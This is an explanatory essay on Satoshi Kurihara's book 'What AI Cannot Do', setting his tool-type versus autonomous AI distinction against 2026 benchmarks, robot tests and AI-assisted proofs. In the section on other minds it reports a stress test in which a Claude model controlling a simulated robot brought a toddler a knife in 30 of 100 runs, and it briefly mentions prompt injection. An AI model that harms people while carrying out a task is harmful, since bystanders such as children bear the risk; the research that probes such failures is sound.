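# Satoshi Kurihara's "AI ni wa dekinai" (What AI Cannot Do): its claims about the limits of AI

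## The book, its author and its reception

*AIにはできない* (2024), read *AI ni wa dekinai* and meaning "What AI Cannot Do", is a short book for general readers by Satoshi Kurihara, a Japanese researcher in artificial intelligence. It deals with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content after learning from large amounts of data. The subtitle translates as "the limits and possibilities, correctly explained by an AI researcher". The publisher Kadokawa brought the book out in November 2024 as number K-469 of Kadokawa Shinsho, a series of pocket-size paperbacks. It has 238 pages and five chapters, whose titles run in translation:

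1. The History of AI Development Is There for the Future
2. What Generative AI Can and Cannot Do
3. Will AI Help to Lift the Economy?
4. Do You Use AI, or Does AI Use You?
5. Problems to Solve if Society Is to Accept Generative AI

Only the second title is about what the technology can do, so the book is probably less a list of failed tasks than its name suggests. According to the publisher's summary, people talk about ChatGPT and similar systems as if they could do anything, and fear them for that reason, but current AI is far from all-powerful. The summary says the book covers AI's "current limits" and the "possibilities of next-generation AI".

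### Kurihara and his work

Kurihara (born 1965) is a professor in Keio University's Faculty of Science and Technology. He studied at Keio's graduate school and holds a doctorate in engineering. He worked at the basic research laboratories of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, then at Osaka University and the University of Electro-Communications. He took up his present post in 2018. He also directs a Keio research centre on what he calls symbiotic intelligence and heads a laboratory for generative AI.

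Kurihara's own research is on the kind of AI that he expects to come next. His Keio University faculty profile, *Kurihara, Satoshi*, gives the aim as an "autonomous and general intelligent architecture" that can coexist with people, and lists complex networks and distributed autonomous systems among his specialities. Because he is working on a different kind of AI, he has good reason to know where current generative systems fall short, and also some reason to see them as a stage on the way to his own project. In an article written before ChatGPT, *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The truth about the AI threat, and symbiosis between people and AI"), he conceded that Japan had fallen far behind the United States and China in machine learning. He thought it had not fallen far behind in autonomy and generality, and could still win a firm position there.

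When the book came out, Kurihara was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's learned society for the field. JSAI lists him as its twentieth president, in office from 28 June 2024. Yoichi Motomura of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology now holds the post. The handover came after 25 May 2026, when a JSAI press release still quoted Kurihara as president (JSAI, 2026).

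### Tool-type and autonomous AI

Kurihara's whole argument turns on one distinction, and he was already drawing it before ChatGPT existed.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative AI that learns to predict text and is built on a design called the Transformer. Kurihara's 2024 article for the communications ministry's policy journal, *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* ("The social change that symbiosis between people and AI brings"), describes the Transformer as a mechanism that only learns how words connect. He finds it astonishing that such a simple mechanism can do so much. He uses "symbiosis" (kyōsei) to mean a society in which people and AI live together on the basis of trust.

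Some people call ChatGPT general-purpose AI because it accepts almost any question. Kurihara accepts the term only in the sense that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool. He compares it to a camper's multi-bladed pocket knife, which holds many tools. The camper has to decide which one to use, and a skilled camper gets more out of the knife. This is tool-type AI (dōgu-gata AI). A person decides what it is for, and nobody can use it for something they can't imagine.

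Autonomous AI (jiritsu-gata AI) would be like a pocket knife that reads the situation and picks the right blade by itself. Kurihara argues that it needs a purpose, which current AI lacks, because nothing acts unprompted without a reason. Living things have the purpose of staying alive, whereas a machine's designer gives it a broad purpose, such as keeping the house clean or helping someone with their work. The machine then has to work out concrete aims that serve this purpose in the circumstances, which Kurihara calls sub-goals, and carry them out at the best time and in the best way.

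Kurihara draws the same distinction in his pre-ChatGPT article, starting from ordinary usage. People speak of automatic washing machines, he points out, but never of autonomous ones. The manufacturer of an automatic machine decides its purpose and builds in only the behaviour that serves it, whereas an autonomous machine has the purpose itself and must judge which action fits. By that test, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog AIBO are automatic, even if they seem to have a will of their own. Insects are also nearly automatic, because they are born with their rules and only select among them. Animals that learn count as autonomous, because they can try new behaviour and add it to what they already do.

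This older test is stricter than the one in Kurihara's 2024 article, which requires a system to have a purpose, read the situation and choose sub-goals well, but no longer requires it to learn new behaviour. A system that plans well with a fixed set of skills would therefore meet the 2024 definition but not the earlier one.

A third version comes from his work on weapons, the subject of a paperback he wrote in 2019. *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* ("AI robots that cross the border between science fiction and reality"; Kurihara, 2025), a set of slides for a conference on security and trade, reuses a scale from 2019. At the lowest level, a person handles the weapon directly and pulls the trigger. At the second, a person still pulls the trigger but the machine does most of what follows, as with a homing missile; he puts the household air conditioner on the same level. The "Roomba type" follows its program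 up to and including pulling the trigger, and cannot cope with anything the programmers failed to foresee. The "Terminator type" is given a purpose and decides its own actions. Kurihara notes that AI able to live alongside people also belongs on this level, which puts the helpful companion of his symbiotic society in the same technical class as the killer robot of the films. He places AI that generates its own purposes above this level, as a step towards superintelligence.

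As that last step shows, Kurihara uses "autonomous" in a narrow sense. An autonomous AI has no free will, and people give it its ultimate purpose. In both journal articles, he warns against letting an AI rewrite that purpose. So when he says that current AI lacks a purpose, he means that it has no standing goal it could pursue without being asked. This is a claim about how AI is currently built, and further engineering can make it false.

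### What "cannot" means in the title

Kurihara argues that current generative AI is a powerful tool but far from all-powerful. It answers when someone asks, and what it achieves depends on the person using it. He expects that autonomous AI that can live alongside people will follow. The "cannot" in the title refers to AI as it stood in 2024.

Kurihara clearly expects AI to overcome its current limits. In *Japan will be a grand testing ground*, a FRIDAY DIGITAL interview about the book, he says that AI is a tool that cannot make its own decisions and act on them, but that AI that can "will surely emerge in the future". Near the end of the 2024 article he goes further, writing that AI will certainly overtake people in function and that, in that sense, there seems to be nothing it will remain unable to do.

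Kurihara's reading of the field's history also suggests that he does not regard any present limit as final, which may explain the first chapter's title. He counts almost seventy years since the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting usually taken as the start of AI research. Textbooks record two booms since then that ended in failure. In the first, researchers invented search methods, but their computers could solve little more than simple puzzles. The second produced expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge. Kurihara argues that the first boom succeeded in hindsight, because its methods reached practical use once faster computers, the internet and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had arrived. From the second boom onward, the great obstacle was giving machines common sense and the ability to take in a situation through the senses, and he thinks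 large language models are now overcoming it.

He also expected the change soon. Developers were already finding ways to run LLMs as agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and Kurihara took this as a sign that the age of tool-type AI was ending. By 2025 he also thought more highly of the tools themselves. In the security slides he rated generative AI above people in analysis, reasoning and judgement. His reservations there were about reliability, namely hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, and injection, where someone slips it hostile instructions.

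### Related texts and reception

The book's library record gives its chapter titles and a summary. The sources for the steps of its argument are the 2024 journal article, the FRIDAY interview and a later article, *AI による人の変容と安全保障についての考察* ("Reflections on how AI transforms people, and on security"; Kurihara, 2026), published in the May 2026 journal of CISTEC, a Japanese centre for security export control. The claims in these texts are Kurihara's own, but he may have worded them differently in the book.

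The book and the articles seem closely related. When Kurihara brings in the pocket knife in the 2024 article, he says he has already mentioned it, but no knife appears earlier in the text. He may well have taken the passage from a longer manuscript, and the book, from the same year, is the obvious candidate. This is an inference, since an earlier mention could also have been cut from the article. The book's link to the CISTEC article is easier to see. The article's third heading, a question about whether AI will help to raise the level of the economy, differs in Japanese by one noun from the title of the book's third chapter, and Kurihara uses the chapter's noun in the first sentence under the heading. He answers with an emphatic yes, but adds that the improvement will be brief if people go on using AI as they do now.

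Of the three, only the interview is directly about the book, but it needs the most care. The English version is clumsy and at one point seems to reverse Kurihara's meaning. In a passage about a widening gap between people, he is quoted as predicting that the convenience of ChatGPT "will make more and more people think for themselves", though the passage only makes sense if they stop doing so. His articles are the safer guide when the wording matters.

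The FRIDAY DIGITAL interview is undated, but it mentions that Demis Hassabis won the Nobel Prize "this year", which places it in late 2024, around the time the book went on sale. The interviewer, Izumi Nakagawa, spends little time on what AI cannot do. The conversation covers the loss of office jobs, how to question ChatGPT, outdoor play and reading novels as training for the brain, and finally Japan's readiness for robots like Doraemon, the robot cat of the manga. The headline comes from that last topic, and the article ends with a brief notice of the book. Searches for the Japanese title and the ISBN found no newspaper or journal reviews and no sales figures, but this doesn't show whether the book succeeded or was neglected.

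In January 2026 Kadokawa published *AIの倫理* (*AI no rinri*, 2026) in the same series, as number K-502, at 268 pages. Kurihara edited this book and wrote its introduction. Other contributors discuss shared data resources, a redesign of AI that starts from cognition, and the legal pitfalls of developing and using generative AI. In *AI Ethics*, a note for his university, Kurihara (2026) explains that twelve researchers were involved and that each chapter runs to about 10,000 Japanese characters. He calls the book a collection of problem statements and asks readers to complete it with their own thoughts.

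When Kadokawa introduced the first volume in 2024, the worry was that people took AI to be all-powerful. The worry behind the new volume is that people depend on it. In the 2026 note, Kurihara writes that AI has surpassed human capabilities in supporting advanced thought, and that its progress has created this new problem. He complains that Japan has an accelerator for the use of AI, but hardly anyone there discusses the brakes that education needs.

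## What language models lack, according to Kurihara

In his 2024 article, Kurihara lists what AI would need before it could act unprompted: a purpose, senses, a way of switching between quick and careful thinking, and an understanding of what other people have in mind. He attributes the shortcomings he is most definite about to ChatGPT "alone" or the Transformer "alone". The qualification matters because he was describing a bare chatbot, and he knew that developers were already building agents around LLMs and researchers were putting them into robots.

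### The same kitchen, twice

Take Kurihara's broad purpose of keeping the house clean, and imagine a kitchen after dinner.

With tool-type AI, a person notices the dirty dishes, decides to put them in the dishwasher and tells a robot to load it. The robot loads it and stops, leaving the crumbs on the floor because nobody mentioned them. If a pan doesn't fit, the person asks a chatbot how to get burnt rice off it.

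A robot with autonomous AI works from an order the family gave weeks ago and gets no new instructions tonight. It sees the dishes and notices that one person is still eating. It infers that he wants to keep his plate, so it starts with the pans, a sub-goal that serves its standing purpose. Then a glass breaks just as a child walks in. The robot has to block the child's way at once, and can then plan again, dealing with the glass first and the dishes later. It might also fetch the child's slippers before anyone asks.

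Kurihara thinks people would like this. They prefer an easy life, he writes, and find it tiresome to give detailed orders.

### Purpose and sub-goals

Kurihara puts purpose first because the right blade of a pocket knife depends on whether someone wants to open a tin or cut a rope. ChatGPT has no purpose of its own to judge by between one question and the next.

Language models have, however, come much further in choosing the right tool for a task than in starting work unasked. When a programmer asks an agent to repair some software, the agent decides for itself which files to read, what to test, and what to try next if a repair fails. In doing so, it sets sub-goals in Kurihara's sense.

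The best-known measure of how far this goes comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the tasks to an agent and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can work unaided. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that takes a person two hours, and it usually does such a job several times faster. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary too much with the set-up.

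The length of the tasks that AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has grown quickly. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The margin of error on the second figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell good models apart. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new results on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January,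 Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the length would exceed about 40 hours by the end of 2026.

Keeping a house clean, by contrast, never ends, and it's hard to write a test that tells a computer whether the robot has done it well. Agents are weaker on work like that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of those evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A working week is therefore a fair description of the length of task agents can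 do when the problem is well specified, but it is much too generous for ordinary office work.

Kurihara can't deny that an agent pursuing a user's goal is autonomous just because a person set the goal, since in his account people also set the purpose of an autonomous AI. He asks that the purpose be broad and that the machine judge when and how to act on it. "Fix this bug" is too narrow, because the agent is finished once the bug is gone. An agent told to "keep this website running" that wakes every ten minutes to check the site comes much closer to what he describes. Its reliance on a timer may not rule out autonomy, since animals didn't choose their drive to survive either, and hunger prompts them to act much as the timer prompts the agent.

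By Kurihara's 2024 definition, then, a language model with a standing order and some way to start running on its own is autonomous, even if it isn't very good at acting autonomously. ChatGPT lacked a purpose mostly because of how people had set it up, and changing that didn't require a new kind of AI.

### Senses and changing course

Kurihara writes that people rarely think using only what they already know. They keep seeing and hearing while they deliberate, choose whatever suits their purpose at that moment, and can drop what they are doing if something sudden happens. ChatGPT by itself can think only with the knowledge it acquired in training, so he considers it incapable of this kind of adaptation.

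AI agents have largely overcome that obstacle in work on a computer. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message is thinking about something it never learned in training. METR's typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem, and an agent that couldn't change its plan would make no progress.

The physical world is harder for language models. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis let them control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could carry forward only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes,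 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra had perfect scores for playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All the models could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way.

The models did badly at housework. In 90 episodes in total, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The robot in the example above would reach the kitchen easily but probably fail at the first plate. The stricter test of autonomy in Kurihara's pre-ChatGPT article requires new behaviour. The practice notes partly meet it, since a model can try something, write down what worked and use it again.

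Another simulated test, RoboColiseum, gives an idea of how much a model's ability to adapt depends on the systems around it. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) describes the test in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* ("Upset at the RoboColiseum"). When the researchers stopped telling the model how far its movements had missed, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and it needed about twice as many planning decisions. When they removed the record of its earlier actions, it could place a block in a box in only two of four layouts, while the complete system managed all four. In both failures it picked up the block and then repeated the same useless movement. Kurihara was right to specify "alone", because a model without feedback or memory does get stuck, but engineers can supply both.

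They have been slower to make models good at interpreting images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated run and every close variant of a question.

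Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That figure depends partly on the choice of questions, since the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. It is a share of errors, so it doesn't mean that models misread most pictures.

Models do far worse on tasks that require looking around an image repeatedly, which are the closest to what Kurihara has in mind. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but the gap was very large in mid-2026.

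In his 2025 slides on security, Kurihara rates AI's sensing far above people's in both speed and accuracy. The claim is plausible for a system trained to recognise one kind of object, but it doesn't fit a general language model looking at a table of mugs.

Robot control is improving so fast that any of these scores may soon be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

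### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists call quick, automatic responses System 1 and slow, deliberate thought System 2. Kurihara argues that autonomous AI needs both and must switch between them as the situation requires. In the kitchen example, blocking the child's way is System 1, and making the new plan is System 2. He expected engineers to build such AI before long.

Kurihara is more generous to ChatGPT here than the book's title suggests. He thinks advanced logic and mathematics are difficult for the Transformer alone, since it learns only how words connect. Yet he grants that ChatGPT has made System 2 thinking possible at something like System 1 speed, because it immediately answers questions that a person would have to ponder. He says this thinking stays within what the model has learned, but the model has learned so much that the results can be formidable.

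Kurihara's doubt about logic and mathematics has not held up. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes input for the next, so a network that predicts one word at a time can work through a long argument. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids move, so advanced mathematics is within reach of such systems.

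One possible defence of Kurihara, that a Transformer that writes out its steps is no longer working alone, is getting weaker. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers tested the model without written steps. They put its 50% horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. Their earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

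Reacting quickly in the physical world now looks harder for AI than planning, which Kurihara's article gives little reason to expect. According to 华尔街见闻, the complete system took 32.5 minutes on average in the instruction-following part of RoboColiseum. A robot that slow might plan the clean-up sensibly, but the child would have reached the broken glass long before. Longer reasoning can't always make up for poor visual perception either. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

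### Other minds and omotenashi

Kurihara writes that people can simulate what someone else is thinking, including how that person sees them. A dinner guest who keeps glancing at the clock may realise that the host will take it for boredom. Kurihara warns that people easily assume ChatGPT thinks like a person because it converses as fluently as one, when it has only some of the abilities involved in human thinking.

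Models now do well on written tests of the simpler part of this. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look, one has to separate her false belief from the facts. The no-CoT study lists Sally-Anne questions among those on which GPT-6 Astra did much better, even though it couldn't write out its reasoning. The test covers only the first of Kurihara's two levels, since it doesn't involve Sally's view of the person answering.

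Models have more trouble when they have to gather the facts about other people from a picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models by cause. Errors in perception account for 53% and errors in abstract reasoning for only 5%. Another 41% come from failing to infer something the picture doesn't show directly, which seems to include people's intentions.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, compare the two conditions directly in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.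 The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence about normal use. Still, a model's good judgement in conversation evidently doesn't carry over to surroundings it has to see for itself.

Kurihara defines omotenashi, the Japanese word for attentive hospitality, as inferring another person's situation and doing the best thing at the best moment, before that person has begun to act. The slippers in the kitchen are an example. Omotenashi requires every ability discussed so far, and Kurihara says that AI in 2024 could neither read the mood of a room nor give this kind of help.

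Mistakes also matter more when a robot helps without being asked. Someone who asks for something is usually there to check the result, but a robot that acts first has no such check. None of these tests measures omotenashi itself, but a robot that misunderstands a situation will often guess wrongly what the people in it are about to want.

### Embodiment, and information without a body

In robotics, embodiment (shintaisei) usually means having a body and senses, which language models lack, as described above. Kurihara also uses the word for a property of objects, whose shape, colour and texture prompt people to act. He borrows the term affordance for the action an object prompts, such as sitting on a chair.

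His fuller example is an apple, which invites eating. Green skin also signals that it isn't sweet yet, and a brown patch that part of it is rotten. Someone who can perceive these signals leaves the apple alone, while someone who can't will bite into it, taste something sour or bitter, and know better next time. He thinks using tools well takes the same skill, and that even the best tool is of little use to people who can't perceive what it lets them do.

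A language model learns from text that green apples are sour, without ever tasting one. A RoboColiseum task suggests the limits of such knowledge. 华尔街见闻 reports that a model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it very awkwardly. When the researchers added an instruction to grip the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The model could perform the action but hadn't perceived that the pot required it, which is almost exactly the failure that Kurihara attributes to an inexperienced person.

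Models also performed poorly without information about the shape of their own gripper. This result fits the original idea of affordance better than Kurihara's version. James Gibson, the psychologist who coined the term, held that what an object affords depends on the body of whoever encounters it. Kurihara says that a high chair affords sitting equally to adults and small children, and that the child merely fails to perceive this.

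He then turns to information, which has no size, texture or freshness to feel. Human senses evolved for physical objects. Symbols let people share and record things that aren't present, but a single word conveys very little, so a writer has to build up a context and a reader has to take it in. When someone cuts one remark out of a politician's speech and circulates it, readers can respond only to the surface of the words, just as a shopper would miss the brown patch on the apple if the shopkeeper turned it to the wall.

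Kurihara suggests that the body of a piece of information might consist of the standing of its source, the size of the medium, how fast and by what route it spreads, how fresh it is, and how people have combined it with other information or split it up. The same content with a larger body more easily becomes a fixed idea and has more influence on what people do. He believes people have never been able to perceive these properties, but that they coped before the internet because they had few channels and enough time to work out the context.

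He offers no experimental evidence for this, and he overstates how little people notice about the background of what they read. Most readers do treat a national newspaper differently from an anonymous post, and his own list includes the standing of the source. He is more convincing when he says that people would like to check this background but no longer have the time because there is so much to read. The limit he describes here applies to people. A computer can easily read a message's source, date and route if somebody keeps a record of them, and Kurihara expects autonomous AI to select information for people once the internet preserves these records.

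## Whether AI can create, and what relying on it does to people

Kurihara doesn't include creativity in his list of what AI would need. He says current AI can't create an idea from nothing, but he says the same of people, so this limit doesn't make AI less creative than people.

### Joining ideas

Kurihara argues in his 2024 article that people can draw only on what they have experienced or learned from others. They make something new by combining two ideas they already have, or one of their own with one a colleague offers in a brainstorming session. Each researcher adds a little to what earlier researchers built.

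Some discoveries of the kind that win Nobel Prizes seem to come from nothing. Kurihara attributes them to accidents, in which a failure or chance event introduces an idea nobody was looking for, and the idea connects with something the researcher already knows. Penicillin is a well-known example, though not one Kurihara uses. Mould got into Alexander Fleming's dish of bacteria, and Fleming knew enough about bacteria to see why those around the mould had died.

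In his 2026 article for CISTEC, Kurihara calls ideas "seeds" and says that some people can connect more distant seeds than others can. Anyone can connect two that are close together, so the result is ordinary. The further apart they are, the fresher the result. He describes curiosity as the urge to make such connections. Because that urge has to come from within, he concludes that creation requires autonomy.

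This is also why he distrusts brainstorming among regular colleagues, who can mostly guess what the others will say. He is fond of the old office smoking room because it brought together people from different departments, which made it a promising place for innovation.

The theory is hard to test because almost any new idea looks like a combination of older ones in hindsight, and nobody can measure the distance between two ideas in advance. It works better as a claim that the skill lies in seeing that two distant ideas belong together, since material is easy to find. Kurihara thinks he has seen such a connection being made.

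### A manga from a plot the researchers disliked

TEZUKA2020 was a project to make a new manga in the style of Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989), the creator of Astro Boy. The memory-chip maker Kioxia led the project, and Kurihara was in charge of the AI, which predated ChatGPT and was much cruder. According to Kioxia's *What is science, the future, and freedom?* (2020), staff at the artist's company, Tezuka Productions, broke 130 of his stories down into 13 phases (later accounts put the number of works at 160). The AI learned from these and produced more than 100 plots. Only about 20% made sense as stories.

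Makoto Tezuka, the artist's son, who led the creative side, received ten plots. In Google Arts & Culture's *The Philosophy Behind the Latest Osamu Tezuka x AI Project* (2020), the project's leader, Ryohei Orihara, recalls that most of the plots the engineers were confident about did not appeal to Makoto. Kurihara puts it more bluntly, saying that the creators immediately rejected the coherent plots as dull or as ideas anyone could have had, and praised one that the researchers considered nonsense. That plot became "Paidon" ("Phaedo" in English), which the magazine *Morning* began publishing in February 2020.

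The researchers' doubts are understandable given the plot, which appears in Kioxia's *Can AI Be “Creative”?*. The hero makes offerings to the gods in Hibiya, a district of Tokyo, loses his memory, rescues a hostage, and finally defeats a "life-sustaining gas". The AI also suggested that he was an actor. The human creators added settings, fixed plot holes, and worked out a father and a childhood for the hero that never appear on the page.

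Kurihara's explanation is that the professionals could connect pieces that were too far apart for the researchers. He may be right. The project shows that an experienced creator can get more from a strange outline than from a tidy one, but not that the strangeness made the manga better, because nobody drew one from a coherent plot for comparison.

Nobody tried outlines made by rolling dice either, which would have been a revealing comparison. Atsushi Kunimatsu, a Kioxia engineer on the project, said that the AI could only choose at random when combining material. If so, people supplied nearly everything except the surprise. *Morning*'s editor, Toshihiro Miura, at first turned the manga down because people had done too much of the work. In Kioxia's *What potential did world's first manga created in collaboration* (2020), he said he still found the story far from perfect.

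Kurihara also concludes that if creating means joining ideas, a machine can do it too, and that one that has read vast numbers of papers has many possible connections to try. The manga project had plenty of connections, but no way to tell the good ones from the bad without asking Makoto Tezuka.

### Discovery by AI in 2026

In the FRIDAY DIGITAL interview, Kurihara says that today's AI can answer questions but only humans discover and invent. In the 2024 article, he writes that it is only a matter of time before AI overtakes people in creative work, and he thinks an effort to have AI make a Nobel-level discovery by 2050 is likely to succeed. The two statements are mostly consistent, because the interview is about AI in 2024 and the article is about the decades after it. Both can now be compared with results.

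On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

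Alpöge played a large part. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in an easier area of mathematics, then moved it to one where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

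Less famous results need much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

The proof seems to suit Kurihara's theory. It started from two ideas that might work together, and a number theorist Torres cites said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Nobody can yet say which Alpöge and Claude found. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

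Even Kurihara's accident has a counterpart in Claude's work on mathematics. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it improved a related result without being asked, raising the share of the relevant points proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that the work showed AI could do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

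AI also builds on earlier work. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, hours after a rival team announced closely related results. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on an unusual strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. Kurihara's theory holds that human researchers work the same way, so on his theory this reliance doesn't count against AI.

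A case from biology is harder to judge. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there.

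The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times.

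If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents were a very fast tool in Kurihara's sense. If they found the enzyme system without that guidance, they made a discovery, even if somebody else had made it first. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

AI has done much better at mathematics than at manga plots, partly because Lean automatically rejects bad proofs. An AI can therefore try a huge number of connections and keep the ones that hold. But finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory work, and no program can tell a promising plot from a silly one the way Makoto Tezuka could. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

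In mathematics, then, the claim that only humans make discoveries no longer holds, and Kurihara's date of 2050 looks far too cautious. Tao had recently been similarly cautious, guessing that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. People still chose the problem, which matters if creation must begin with curiosity, as Kurihara now argues.

### Efficiency and innovation

In the CISTEC article, Kurihara warns that AI may lift the economy only briefly. His warning depends on a contrast between saving time and making something new.

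Kurihara points out that reading is the slowest part of working with a long report. AI can summarise a pile of documents within minutes, so people can concentrate on judging the results and making decisions. He considers the time saved enormous, but its value depends on what people do with it, and the savings stop once there is nothing left to trim. Innovation has no such limit, so he wants people to use AI mainly for creative work.

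He thinks this is urgent for Japan, which has few natural resources and is losing ground in production. Yet Japan uses generative AI less than other countries do. He suspects that Japanese workers were slow to adopt digital systems because they were diligent enough to do their jobs well without them.

The contrast is too sharp. Any single saving has a limit, but economies have grown for two centuries partly through a series of savings, each of which somebody had to invent. Kurihara's best example of AI in creative work is also a gain in speed. A writer who sends a draft to colleagues may wait days for comments, and by then the story has faded from memory. A chatbot replies while the story is still vivid. Creators have told Kurihara that this changes how they think.

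### The ability to connect

Kurihara says that asking ChatGPT a question is like consulting hundreds of millions of people, whereas a brainstorming session has five or six. ChatGPT should be full of ideas that a user would never have had alone. In practice, he finds it hard to get unexpected answers because ordinary questions bring ordinary replies, so he recommends giving the AI varied roles and situations. He expects autonomous AI to make this easier one day by working out what someone is trying to do and offering a suitable idea without being asked.

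He also tells FRIDAY DIGITAL that people shouldn't use ChatGPT one-on-one, because they will get nothing beyond their own ability, and that it should instead be one member of a brainstorming group. This advice fits poorly with his articles, which praise bouncing ideas off an AI. The 2026 article even rates that above brainstorming with people, since people who arrange to meet have already chosen each other and tend to be alike. The advice makes most sense as a remedy for dull questions, because the AI's answers depend on what it is asked, and a group asks things that none of its members would have asked alone.

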